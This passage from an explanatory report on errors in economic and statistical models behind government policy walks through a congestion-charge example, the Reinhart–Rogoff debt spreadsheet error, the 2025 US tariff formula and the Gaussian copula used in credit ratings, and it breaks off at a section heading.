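# Catching errors in model-based policy proposals before governments adopt them

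## How models enter policy and where errors arise

Governments base many of their rules and budgets on formal models. A model is equations or code that turns data and assumptions into a number a policy relies on, such as a toll, the capital a bank must hold or the number of hospital beds a country should prepare. Some models are statistical estimates from past data, some simulate a population person by person, and some are a few columns in a spreadsheet.

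Governments commonly use models when making policy. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) reports that UK departments kept 962 "business-critical" models on their central registers. Departments used at least six definitions of the term, but it roughly covers models that drive major funding decisions or whose errors could cause serious financial, legal or reputational harm. Departments had used models to plan the NHS test and trace service, allocate teacher training places and estimate the cost of the financial settlement for leaving the European Union. The National Audit Office sampled 75 of the UK models and found no public information about 45 of them. EU policymakers also use models to estimate the environmental, economic and social effects of policy options, and the European Commission's online catalogue, *MIDAS*, documents the models that have contributed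 to impact assessments since July 2017.

US bank regulators define "model" more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, reserves the term for complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. That definition may suit a bank deciding where to focus its checks, but it is too narrow for public policy, because a spreadsheet can influence a national debate about debt as much as any simulation can.

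### From a traffic count to a bylaw

Several people are involved in turning a model into a rule. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guide for its analysts, names four roles: a commissioner who asks the question, an analyst who works out the answer, an assurer who checks the work, and an approver who confirms that the checking was adequate. Others then write the press release or draft the law.

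Take an invented city that wants 20% fewer cars in its centre and plans a daily charge to get there. It needs to know how strongly drivers respond to price. Two years earlier the city raised its parking fees, which made the average car trip into the centre 10% more expensive, and roadside counters then recorded 5% fewer cars. Those are the data. A short script divides the second figure by the first to get the elasticity, meaning the percentage fall in traffic for each 1% rise in cost. The estimate is 0.5. A trip now costs £10 on average, so the script works out the charge as follows:

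charge = (target cut ÷ elasticity) × trip cost = (0.20 ÷ 0.5) × £10 = £4

The headline prediction is that a £4 charge will cut traffic by a fifth. The clause in the bylaw sets a £4 charge for every car entering the centre between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.

Something can go wrong at every step. Suppose the analyst loses one road's readings from after the fee rise while merging the counter files. Traffic actually fell by only 2.5%, so the elasticity is 0.25 and the city needs a charge of £8. A £4 charge will achieve half the cut the city promised. Or suppose the script looks up the cost of a trip in a table of old prices and finds £8 instead of £10, so it calculates a charge of £3.20.

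The estimate can be wrong even when the data are correct and the code does what the analyst intended. Perhaps a tram line opened in the month the parking fees rose, and the tram accounts for three of the five percentage points. Drivers' response to price is then only 0.2, and the right charge is £10.

Information about uncertainty is lost when an estimate becomes a headline. The analyst's report may have put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, so that a £4 charge would cut traffic by 12% to 28%, but the press release gives only the middle of that range. The National Audit Office found a similar pattern in 12 case studies, with little detailed analysis of uncertainty and departments generally presenting a single best estimate.

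Writing the policy into a bylaw can introduce more errors. The bylaw has to name charging hours, so some drivers set off earlier and cross the line at ten to seven. The city's counters run only from seven to seven, so they show the promised fall in traffic even though the queue has moved earlier. The model's data also don't show how drivers respond to a charge this large, because parking fees had raised the cost of a trip by 10%, whereas a £4 charge raises it by 40%. If the council then uses the same 0.5 to set a charge for lorries, it is relying on a figure that came only from cars.

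### What each check tests

Researchers have separate terms for different ways of testing a result, but have not always used them consistently. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, call a claim computationally reproducible if other people can obtain its results again from the study's own data and methods. The claim is robust if its results hold up when someone analyses the same data in other reasonable ways, and replicable if fresh data give the same results. The corresponding tests are reproduction, robustness checks and replication.

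*A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) separates "computational" from "recreate" reproducibility. In a computational check, someone reruns the original code on the original data (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023). In a recreate check, the code or the exact dataset is unavailable, so the checker rebuilds the analysis from the paper's description and the underlying source. The second is the stronger test. A checker who reruns the city's script on the merged file will get 0.5 every time, with the road still missing, while one who starts from the raw counter files may get a different number and notice the mistake.

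Here, "validation" means comparing a model's outputs with what happens in the world. The Government Analysis Function's guide uses the word for checking that an analysis suits its users' purpose, while the Federal Reserve uses it for a wider process and calls the comparison with real events "outcomes analysis". For a new policy, this comparison is the hardest check to carry out beforehand, because the events that matter most have not happened yet.

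A result that passes one of these checks may still fail the next. The city's figure of 0.5 could reproduce exactly and hold for different weeks or statistical methods, but then come out at 0.2 in a neighbouring city that raised its fees without opening a tram line. Even replication in ten cities would not show how drivers will respond to a £4 charge that starts at seven. An exact reproduction also doesn't show that the code is right. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of their studies, even though more than 85% of the published claims reproduced.

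Two further safeguards concern who examines a proposal and when it takes effect, more than the numbers themselves. Adversarial review is examination by people who are independent of the authors and whose job or interest is to find faults. Staged adoption means introducing a policy in steps, such as a trial calculation, a pilot, a parallel run or a law with an expiry date, and deciding after each step how to proceed.

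### Four kinds of error

The congestion example contains different kinds of mistakes, and the practical way to tell them apart is by which check could have revealed each one.

A *calculation error* is a mistake in data handling, code or arithmetic that makes the model compute something other than what its authors describe. The lost road and the old prices are both examples. A checker can find such an error by reproducing the results, provided they read the code or go back to the raw data. If the authors release their files, this is the easiest kind of error to find before a decision, because the check requires no new facts about the world.

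An *assumption error* occurs when an analyst computes correctly from a false or untested premise. For example, an analyst might estimate the effect of parking fees on traffic by assuming that nothing else changed that month, when a new tram line had also opened. Reproducing the analysis will confirm the result without revealing the error. A robustness check can reveal it, but only if somebody thinks to vary that assumption, for instance by comparing roads near the tram with roads far from it. Replicating the study somewhere without a new tram line would also reveal it.

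A *feedback error* arises because people change their behaviour once the model becomes a rule. The old data cannot reveal it, because the drivers in those data faced no bylaw. Validation can reveal it during a pilot or after the charge starts, but only if the city measures something other than the quantity the bylaw names. Counts taken only from seven to seven would suggest that the policy had succeeded. A reviewer who asked "how would I avoid paying this?" might have foreseen the problem, but not its size.

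*Out-of-scope use* means applying a model to a question or range of conditions it was not built or tested for. The car model could pass every check for cars and still be worthless for lorries. The Federal Reserve says that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if misapplied. To find the error, a checker compares the model's intended use with how the rule uses it. This is quick if the model's limits are written down, so the Government Analysis Function wants documentation to record whether an analysis depends on particular conditions to remain valid.

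The boundaries between these types of error are not perfectly sharp. Using 0.5 for a 40% rise in cost is an assumption error if the analyst claimed, without testing it, that the figure held for large price rises. It is out-of-scope use if the analyst reported only on small rises and the council applied the figure to a larger one. The distinction helps show whether a check was needed within the modelling team or between the team and the people drafting the rule.

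### When an error counts as caught

An error in a model behind a policy has four possible outcomes. Someone may find it before the government commits to the policy, and the government then either acts on the finding or ignores it. Someone may find it only after the government has committed, or nobody may find it.

The National Audit Office's audit of one department's accounts for 2020–21 provides an example of the best outcome. It found errors of £800 million and £45 million in the calculations of two financial models, and the department corrected both before publishing the accounts. Nobody had independently verified the models before the audit. Such successes tend to leave little trace because a corrected number causes no scandal, and errors in the fourth group leave none at all. The famous cases therefore come mostly from the middle two outcomes and cannot show how often checking works.

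People working on a policy can know about an error without it being corrected before a decision is made. In October 2012 the UK cancelled its competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, seven weeks after announcing a winner. The transport department had wanted bidders' parent companies to provide loans as a cushion against insolvency, and had told bidders that a model would determine the size of those loans. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that members of the project team knew from an early stage that the department had developed the model for a different purpose, which was to calibrate how it would share revenue risk with the operator when national income rose or fell. Using it to size the loans was therefore out of scope. Within days of the decision on the loans, and weeks before the award, outside lawyers also raised concerns about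 how officials had set them. The inquiry saw no sign that these concerns reached the minister, who approved the award on the basis of papers that misdescribed the process.

The same model also produced a calculation error that nobody seems to have known about. Its outputs were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as cash sums, so the loan figures came out nearly 50% too low. The inquiry found no record that anyone had audited the model.

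Someone with the power to change the decision therefore has to learn of the error before the decision is made, and in a form they can act on. The Federal Reserve includes this in what it calls "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. The lawyers in 2012 had the expertise and independence but not the standing. They told the project team leader and the department's own lawyers, but took it no further because they understood that the decision would not be reopened.

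### Whether the model mattered

Even a serious error in a model may have done no harm to policy, because politicians may have already made the decision and cited the model only to support it. Suppose the mayor of the invented city had promised a £4 charge during the election campaign, and the analyst's estimate happened to support it a year later. Correcting the lost road would have changed the report but not the bylaw.

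A policy can be blamed on a model error only if a correct model would have given a materially different number and that number would have led to a different decision. The first condition is a technical question that a competent checker can usually settle. The second concerns what officials would have done, and the evidence for it varies in strength. The evidence is strongest when the rule contains the model's formula or output, because a change in the number then changes the obligation. Records showing that officials changed course after seeing the result are also good evidence. A minister quoting the figure in a speech after the decision is poor evidence, since ministers quote whatever figures support their decisions.

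Official papers can overstate a model's role in a decision. In the rail competition, a committee of senior officials departed from the published method in June 2012 and set the loans according to its own view of how much capital was appropriate. Yet the briefing to the minister stated that the department had calculated the loan to hold the probability of default at 4.4%, as the model was supposed to do. A historian with only the briefing would conclude that the model had determined the size of the loan. The Department for Transport's inquiry, which also had interviews and internal documents, took no view on whether another bidder would have won if the department had sized the loans properly.

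How much a decision depends on a model matters before the decision as well as after it. The Government Analysis Function advises more checking when a decision depends heavily on one analysis, and less when the analysis is one part of a broad evidence base. A department that misstates how much a decision depends on its model will also misjudge how much checking the model needs.

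## Errors of calculation and data: the public debt study and the 2025 tariff formula

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, economists then at the University of Maryland and Harvard, circulated a working paper on government debt in January 2010, while rich countries were borrowing heavily to get through the financial crisis. The *American Economic Review* published a six-page version that May. It reported that economic growth drops once public debt passes 90% of GDP, a country's yearly output, and that threshold became one of the best-known numbers in the budget debates of the next three years. Part of this result came from a spreadsheet formula that left out the last five rows of data.

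### The 90% claim

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010) used no advanced statistics. It sorted each year of data for 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups by public debt (below 30% of GDP, 30% to 60%, 60% to 90%, and above 90%), then compared growth across the groups. Mean growth was 4.1% a year in the lowest group, 2.8% in both middle groups and −0.1% in the highest. Median growth fell less sharply, from about 3% in the middle groups to 1.6% in the highest. In a longer series reaching back to 1790, mean growth was 1.7% when debt was above 90%. The paper reported "no obvious link between debt and growth" below 90%.

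The journal's May issue publishes short papers from the American Economic Association's annual meeting without its usual refereeing. Rogoff (2013) wrote in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* that such papers were "effectively accorded working paper status" at the time, so their authors did not have to post data.

Politicians began citing the 90% figure before the journal had printed the study. George Osborne used it in a lecture in February 2010, three months before he became UK finance minister. Central Banking's *High debt heralds new rate policy* reported that he quoted the study as showing an imminent risk of a debt trap at 90%, a stronger claim than a comparison of growth rates can support. In mid-2011 Olli Rehn, the EU's economics commissioner, cited a "90-percent rule" in a talk included in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Debt, Governance, and Growth*, and noted that European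 debt was already at about 85%. In the United States, Representative Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan called the finding "conclusive empirical evidence". *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that it was the only evidence the plan offered on how high debt affects growth.

### How 2.2% became −0.1%

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin examined the study's original spreadsheet. They found three main faults in the postwar average for high-debt countries.

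The spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44, but the countries ran down to row 49, so the average left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in the period, but Belgium had 25 such years, more than any other country, and its growth in those years averaged 2.6%.

Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out 1946–50 for Australia and Canada, and 1946–49 for New Zealand. Debt was above 90% in all fourteen country-years. New Zealand's growth in its four missing years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. Without those years, its only entry in the high-debt group was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%.

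The third fault lay in the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's high-debt years and then averaged the countries, so each country counted once however long it had stayed in the group. Britain spent 19 years there, with average growth of 2.4%. If the group had held only Britain and New Zealand, the two ways of averaging would have given:

- by country: (−7.6 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = −2.6%
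- by year: (−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) ÷ 20 = 1.9%

The real group held seven countries once the spreadsheet had dropped the others. Someone had also miscopied New Zealand's −7.6 as −7.9. The published figure was therefore the mean of seven numbers, for Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States in that order:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) ÷ 7 = −0.1%

The entry for New Zealand, a small country, came from a single year. Replacing it with 2.6%, the country's average over all five of its high-debt years, raises the headline result by about 1.5 percentage points, to 1.4%.

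Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with each combination of the faults:

| Calculation | Mean growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All available data, counted by year | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Country weighting only | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and country weighting | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weighting | 0.3% |
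| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the miscopied figure | −0.1% |

Most of the error comes from combining the exclusions with the weighting, since each fault has little effect alone. The exclusions leave New Zealand with one very bad year, and the weighting counts that year as heavily as all 19 of Britain's. The spreadsheet error, which got most of the press attention, lowers the growth estimate by another 0.3 percentage points.

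### Which of the faults were errors

The spreadsheet range and the miscopied figure are plain calculation errors, and nobody has defended them.

Competent economists disagree about the weighting. One year's growth in a country resembles the next year's, so 19 British years carry less than 19 times as much information as one year. Herndon and colleagues accept that this could justify some departure from counting by year. Rogoff adds that country weighting stops the peculiarities of one country from dominating the result, though in this case it let them dominate. The choice of weighting also seems to matter less than either side implied, since the two methods give 2.2% and 1.9% in the table when the data are complete.

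The excluded years are harder to classify. Rogoff says he and Reinhart left out postwar observations when they still had doubts about the data. There were grounds for such doubts, since sources disagree, for instance, on whether New Zealand's great boom and bust came in 1950–51 or a year later. They also left out Spain for 1959–80, a period of low debt and very fast growth that would have helped their case, which counts against the suspicion that they picked data to suit it. But they kept the United States for 1946–49, when demobilisation was shrinking its economy, and dropped the same years for three countries that mostly grew fast then. Herndon and colleagues say Reinhart and Rogoff have never explained the difference.

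Whatever the reason for the exclusions, readers could not see them. The paper reported 96 observations above 90%, but the full data held 110 and the spreadsheet averaged only 71. Others can test the judgement behind an exclusion if the paper discloses it, but an undisclosed exclusion makes the calculation differ from its description. Reinhart and Rogoff have partly accepted this. *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) describes restoring New Zealand's data for 1948 and 1949 as "a coding correction".

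### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error on the night they received the critique. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), published nine days later, they "adamantly" denied selective omission and unconventional weighting. They also complained, fairly, that the critique's first version concentrated on the most dramatic of their four estimates and passed over the postwar median and the two long-run figures, all of which were positive. They said they had only ever used the median in public, which put growth about one percentage point lower when debt exceeded 90% of GDP.

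They also pointed to a fuller study that had already superseded the 2010 paper. *Debt Overhangs* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012) looked only at spells of at least five years with debt above 90%, and found growth more than a percentage point lower than in other periods. Average growth in those high-debt spells was 2.3%, almost the same as the critics' figure of 2.2%, which was itself down from 3.2% in their 60–90% group. Both sides found slower growth at high debt, but they disagreed about whether it fell sharply.

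Reinhart and Rogoff's erratum of 5 May 2013 changed their original growth estimate more than their replies in the press had suggested. It keeps their country weighting throughout. Fixing the spreadsheet range raises mean growth for debt above 90% of GDP from −0.1% to 0.3%. Correcting the New Zealand data raises it again, to 1.0% with the original data source or 2.0% with that country's historical statistics. With the historical statistics, the corrections close almost the whole gap with the critics' estimate without changing the disputed weights.

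Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*, points out that the erratum also changes the median result. The drop in median growth at the 90% debt line shrinks from about one percentage point to 0.4 points in the version that uses the New Zealand historical statistics, but it is still a full point with the original source. Whether the debt study's favoured claim survives or loses more than half its size therefore depends on which dates one uses for New Zealand's wool boom.

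### Debt thresholds since the critique

A debt threshold at 90% of GDP should show up as a sharp change in growth near that level, and Herndon and colleagues looked for one by splitting the group above it. Postwar growth averaged 2.4% with debt between 90% and 120% of GDP, and 1.6% with debt above 120%. In the series going back to 1790, growth was 2.5% both just below and just above 90%. For 2000–09, they found faster growth above 90% than in the group below it, though only four countries contributed to that figure.

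Reinhart and Rogoff had by then rejected the idea that growth drops sharply once debt passes 90% of GDP. In *Debt and growth revisited*, published in August 2010, they compared the 90% line to a speed limit, since a crash does not go from unlikely at 54 miles an hour to near certain at 56. The clarification got less attention than the original number, and Ryan's budget cited "conclusive" evidence two and a half years later.

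Other economists have mostly found that growth slows gradually as debt rises. The International Monetary Fund's outlook of April 2013, which Reinhart and Rogoff quoted in their defence, summarised existing studies as finding that above a debt ratio of about 95%, a further 10% rise is associated with annual growth 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points lower. Three of the Fund's economists, Andrea Pescatori, Damiano Sandri and John Simon, reported in 2014 that they found no debt ratio beyond which medium-term growth collapsed, and that countries with high but falling debt grew about as fast as others. In 2017, Alexander Chudik and colleagues also found no threshold that applied across countries, although persistently rising debt was associated with slower growth.

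The direction of causation is still disputed. A recession raises the debt ratio by shrinking GDP and tax revenue, even if debt has no effect on growth. Reinhart and Rogoff answer that high-debt spells last 23 years on average, too long for recessions alone to explain. A 2015 post on the economics blog Mainly Macro described the evidence by then as a "rather weak" correlation with no sign that debt was causing the low growth. The correlation is reasonably well established, but governments have little basis for treating 90% as a boundary.

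### Why the error took three years to find

Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their debt and growth data by country, with careful notes on sources. They had not posted the working spreadsheet, which showed the years used, their weighting and where the averaging formula stopped. Dean Baker, an economist and blogger, asked Reinhart for the paper's data in 2010 and got no reply. In a 2015 addendum to his FAQ, Rogoff blames the lack of a reply on the insulting tone of the request, which had called Reinhart the junior author.

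Herndon chose the paper for a course that required every student to replicate a published study. He could not reproduce the averages from the public data and asked three times for the full documentation. Reinhart sent him the spreadsheet on 4 April 2013 and told him to publish whatever he found. He and his teachers posted their critique eleven days later, on 15 April. By then the error had gone uncorrected for more than three years.

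Part of the error was visible in the 2010 paper itself. Its table of long-run growth by country has entries for 14 countries in the column for debt above 90%. Those entries average 2.0%, but the table's bottom line gives 1.7%, which is the average without Australia, Belgium and Canada. A reader could have found this mistake with a pocket calculator in May 2010. Readers could not check the −0.1% figure for the postwar period this way, because the paper gave no country figures for that period.

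Earlier critics had mostly challenged the interpretation. Rogoff cites Ugo Panizza and Andrea Presbitero, who had argued before 2013 that the evidence for a threshold was weak. That objection was available during the budget debates and didn't require the spreadsheet.

### Whether the paper caused austerity

Herndon and colleagues call it "an indisputable fact" that the paper gave austerity policies critical intellectual support. The evidence for this is good, since ministers quoted the paper and Reinhart testified to budget committees in both houses of Congress. But it doesn't show whether governments would have spent more if the spreadsheet had been right.

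The timing suggests that the study did not start the move to austerity. David Cameron, Osborne's party leader, announced an "age of austerity" in April 2009, nine months before the working paper. *When Economists Say What Politicians Want to Hear* (Dorf on Law, 2013), which is hostile to both the paper and the policy, argues that the study drew attention because it confirmed what politicians had already decided. Rehn's talk fits that reading. He said Greece had no alternative to cutting its deficit because private lenders had shut it out, then cited the 90% figure as further support. Ryan's plan relied more heavily on the paper, but it passed only the House and never became law.

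The paper's 90% threshold did not bind any government at the time. Europe's fiscal rules used a debt limit of 60% of GDP, which dates from the Maastricht treaty of 1992. The EU added a 90% threshold, above which countries must reduce debt faster, only in 2024, more than a decade after the budgets in question were passed. Reinhart and Rogoff did not campaign for austerity alone, and repeatedly recommended writing down debt in the weaker eurozone countries. The paper probably made cuts easier to defend, and perhaps harder to oppose, without being the reason for them.

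### The tariff formula of April 2025

With the US "reciprocal" tariffs there is much less doubt that the model mattered, because the government turned a formula's output directly into the rates. President Trump announced them on 2 April 2025, and the Office of the US Trade Representative published a short note on the method. For each country it calculated the tariff that would, in theory, bring the US trade deficit in goods with that country to zero:

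tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

Here φ is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices, and ε is the elasticity of imports with respect to those prices. A 10% tariff with a pass-through of 0.25 raises import prices by 2.5%, and if ε is 4, that increase cuts imports by 10%. The formula gives the tariff at which the cut in imports equals the trade deficit, assuming that exchange rates and the rest of the economy do not respond enough to matter.

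The trade office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%.

Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out within days that the two values were inconsistent. The elasticity of 4 describes how buyers respond to import prices at the border. The low pass-through appeared to come from research on shop prices, which rise much less because retailers absorb part of the cost. The trade office had cited a study by Alberto Cavallo, Gita Gopinath, Brent Neiman and Jenny Tang, which estimated the pass-through to prices at the border at about 0.945. Neiman publicly objected that the government had misused the work.

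In 2024, for example, the United States imported about $136.6 billion of goods from Vietnam and exported $13.1 billion, leaving a deficit of $123.5 billion.

| | Pass-through 0.25 | Pass-through 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| ε × φ | 1.00 | 3.78 |
| Tariff from the formula | 90% | 24% |
| After halving | about 45% (announced as 46%) | 12% |

The announced rate for the European Union was 20%. With the higher pass-through, the formula gives about 5% after halving, so the 10% minimum would have applied.

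The trade office argued in its note that nobody could realistically measure the effect of thousands of foreign tariffs, taxes and regulations one by one, and that the trade deficit could stand in for all of them. It justified the low pass-through by saying that earlier tariffs on China had barely affected retail prices, but this does not answer the objection, because the note defined φ in terms of import prices. Its case for ε was better. Some recent research puts the long-run elasticity nearer 2, and the office said it had chosen 4 to be cautious, because a lower value produces higher tariffs. A corrected formula therefore gives a range of rates, but even with an elasticity of 2 and a pass-through of 0.945, Vietnam's halved rate would be 24%, well below the announced 46%.

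The mismatched pass-through is a calculation error, because the number in the formula was not the quantity the note described. The formula also has a larger error in its assumptions. A country can run a surplus with the United States because it makes clothes cheaply or buys few aircraft, without imposing any unusual barriers. Corinth and Veuger also made this point, and said the formula had no basis in economics even with the right pass-through.

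Anyone with public trade data could check the calculation, and critics found the error within two days, compared with three years for the debt study. But the government published its method only when it announced the rates, so the check came too late to inform the decision. The higher rates took effect on 9 April. Hours later, with bond markets in turmoil, the president suspended them for 90 days for every country except China, whose rate he raised. The country rates that replaced them in August came from negotiations and presidential decisions, and included 20% for Vietnam and 15% for most EU goods. The administration never conceded the error. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise the president to impose tariffs.

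## Errors of assumption: the Gaussian copula in credit ratings and bank capital rules

A model can run exactly as described and still be badly wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies that rate bonds by how likely borrowers are to repay them, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave top grades to trillions of dollars of securities built on American home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) reports that Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of these securities between 2000 and 2007, plus $736 billion of more complex products. Moody's published its method for the complex products, and anyone could rerun it. Much of the error came from one input, the correlation between defaults, for which the agencies had almost no data.

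### How BBB bonds became AAA bonds

A mortgage-backed security is a bond whose payments come from a pool of home loans. The bank that sets it up divides it into tranches, or slices, with a fixed order of payment. The senior tranche is paid first and usually carries the top rating, AAA. Losses fall on the lowest tranche until nothing is left of it, then on the next one up.

The lower-middle tranches, often rated BBB, were hard to sell. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) solved this problem by buying such tranches from many mortgage securities, pooling them and issuing new tranches against the pool. Most of the new tranches by value got AAA ratings. In *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) describes the reasoning that if one BBB security went bad, the next had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time.

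Witt (2010), in *Statement of Gary Witt*, shows how much depends on that premise. Gary Witt was a managing director in Moody's CDO group until September 2005. Take 100 BBB bonds of $1 million each, all with a 5% chance of default, and a senior tranche of $70 million. The tranche loses money only if the pool loses more than $30 million. Moody's method at the time replaced the real bonds with a smaller number of imaginary, fully independent ones:

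- With ten independent bonds of $10 million, more than three must default. The probability is about 0.1%, which earned a rating two notches below the top.
- With twenty independent bonds of $5 million, more than six must default. The probability is about 1 in 30,000, which earned the top rating.

The bonds in the pool are the same in both calculations, and only the assumed degree of independence has changed.

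### The one-factor Gaussian copula

As CDOs came to hold almost nothing but mortgage securities, the assumption that defaults were independent became harder to defend, and the agencies moved to a model that includes correlation directly. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities, such as each borrower's chance of default, into probabilities for the whole group. The Gaussian copula does this with the normal distribution, or bell curve. David X. Li published the best-known application to defaults in 2000, though banks already used closely related models. Heitfield (2009) sets out the simplest version in *The Past as Prologue*.

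Give each borrower *i* a credit score for the coming year, made of two parts:

Yᵢ = √ρ × X + √(1 − ρ) × Uᵢ

All borrowers share the common factor X, which can be thought of as the state of the economy. Uᵢ is borrower i's own luck. X and Uᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.

A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the borrower's overall probability of default, p. If p is 2%, the threshold is −2.05, because a standard normal variable falls below −2.05 in 2% of cases. In general, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

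Now fix X. Once the state of the economy is known, only private luck separates the borrowers, and in a very large pool private luck averages out. The share of borrowers who default is then:

default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × X) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

To find the default rate in a terrible year, put in a terrible value of X. A standard normal variable falls below −3.09 once in 1,000 draws. With p at 2%:

- ρ = 0.1: Φ[(−2.054 + 0.316 × 3.090) ÷ 0.949] ≈ 13%
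- ρ = 0.3: Φ[(−2.054 + 0.548 × 3.090) ÷ 0.837] ≈ 33%

If lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans, the loss rate equals the default rate. A senior tranche that absorbs only losses above 20% of the pool then loses nothing in the first case and loses heavily in the second.

| Pool with a 2% default probability | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate in a median year | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Loss rate, 1-in-10 bad year | 4.1% | 5.3% |
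| Loss rate, 1-in-100 bad year | 8.2% | 17.6% |
| Loss rate, 1-in-1,000 bad year | 12.8% | 33.3% |
| Chance that losses exceed 20% | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 145 |

In an ordinary year (top row), the pool with the higher correlation has *fewer* defaults, so an analyst who has seen only ordinary years could easily mistake the more dangerous pool for the safer one.

The Gaussian copula also has a property called zero tail dependence. As defaults become rarer, the probability that a second borrower defaults, given that the first has, shrinks towards zero, and a higher ρ does not prevent this. With ρ at 0.3, that probability is 33% if each borrower has a 20% chance of default, about 8% if each has a 2% chance, and about 1.5% if each has a 0.1% chance. Under a copula built on the fat-tailed *t* distribution, with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, it levels off at about 16%. A modeller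 who uses the Gaussian version has assumed, often without meaning to, that very safe borrowers almost never fail together. Witt disliked the Gaussian copula for this reason, and thought the problem was worst for CDOs that held highly rated bonds.

### Correlations without data

When S&P introduced its CDO software in November 2001, it set the correlation between two mortgage securities of the same type at 0.3, the figure it used for two companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, trace this to the way the agencies divided their work. One group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. When mortgage securities began to fill the CDO pools, the CDO group made modest changes to its existing method for corporate debt.

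The number borrowed from companies is far too low for mortgage tranches. Homeowners mostly default for private reasons, such as illness or a lost job. These reasons average out across a pool of several thousand loans, so the pool's BBB tranche fails mainly when something hits many borrowers at once, such as a fall in house prices. The same fall makes the BBB tranches of other pools fail too. In the simple model above, the matching tranches of two very large, identical pools would always fail together, however low the correlation between individual borrowers. Heitfield compares a single loan with a senior tranche that has the same 0.9% chance of default. In the worst 2% of years for the economy, the loan has about an 8% chance of default and the tranche about a 46% chance. A rating based on the average chance of default would be the same for both.

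Moody's had no better source for its correlations. Witt calls the ones it used until 2005 "educated guesses" from talks with analysts in each area, and he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Moody's "made them up". The default correlation was 14% between two subprime bonds (subprime loans go to borrowers with poor credit) and 3% between a subprime bond and a prime one. In June 2005 Moody's adopted the Gaussian copula and changed these figures to 27% and 4%. The old figures are correlations between defaults, while the new ones are correlations between the underlying credit scores, so the larger figures do not necessarily mean a stricter assumption. In both sets, the low correlation between prime and subprime bonds makes sense only if house prices do not fall nationwide.

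The new figures rested on more data, but the data came from years of rising house prices and few missed payments. Subprime securities dated only from the 1990s and had been through one mild recession. A larger sample of loans from those years could not have helped, because the analyst needed years with different economic conditions. A simulation by Heitfield shows this. It assumes that the analyst has an unlimited number of loans each year and knows the true correlation, so only the default probability has to be estimated. For a tranche whose true chance of default is 0.91%, most estimates from five years of data fall between 0.03% and 3.5%. With thirty years of data, most still range from 0.3% to 1.8%.

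Witt argues that Moody's would have struggled to justify much higher correlations in 2005, given the historical record and the calm market. Analysts treated past data as the only objective evidence that nobody could dispute, which made it hard to change a method because of a worry about the future. Witt's account of this constraint is fair, but it also means that the agencies treated a lack of evidence about falling prices as evidence that prices would not fall.

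The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was more critical in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). It blamed the inflated ratings on a lack of data on high-risk loans and falling house prices, incorrect correlations, and the agencies' failure to spend money on better models. It also found that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew of lax lending, fraud and unsustainable house prices. Both agencies had publicly warned about the mortgage market as early as 2003 but kept giving inflated ratings until July 2007.

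The subcommittee reports that on a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. By February 2009, according to figures that Heitfield cites, S&P had downgraded $660 billion of the $2.5 trillion in US mortgage securities from 2005–07 that it had first rated AAA, or 27%. Including CDOs and similar vehicles, it had downgraded $1 trillion of $2.9 trillion, which implies downgrades to roughly $340 billion of the $400 billion in the added group. The AAA ratings that relied on a second round of pooling therefore did much worse than those that relied on one. Moody's later replaced its correlation assumptions with figures two to three times as high.

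### How the model entered public rules

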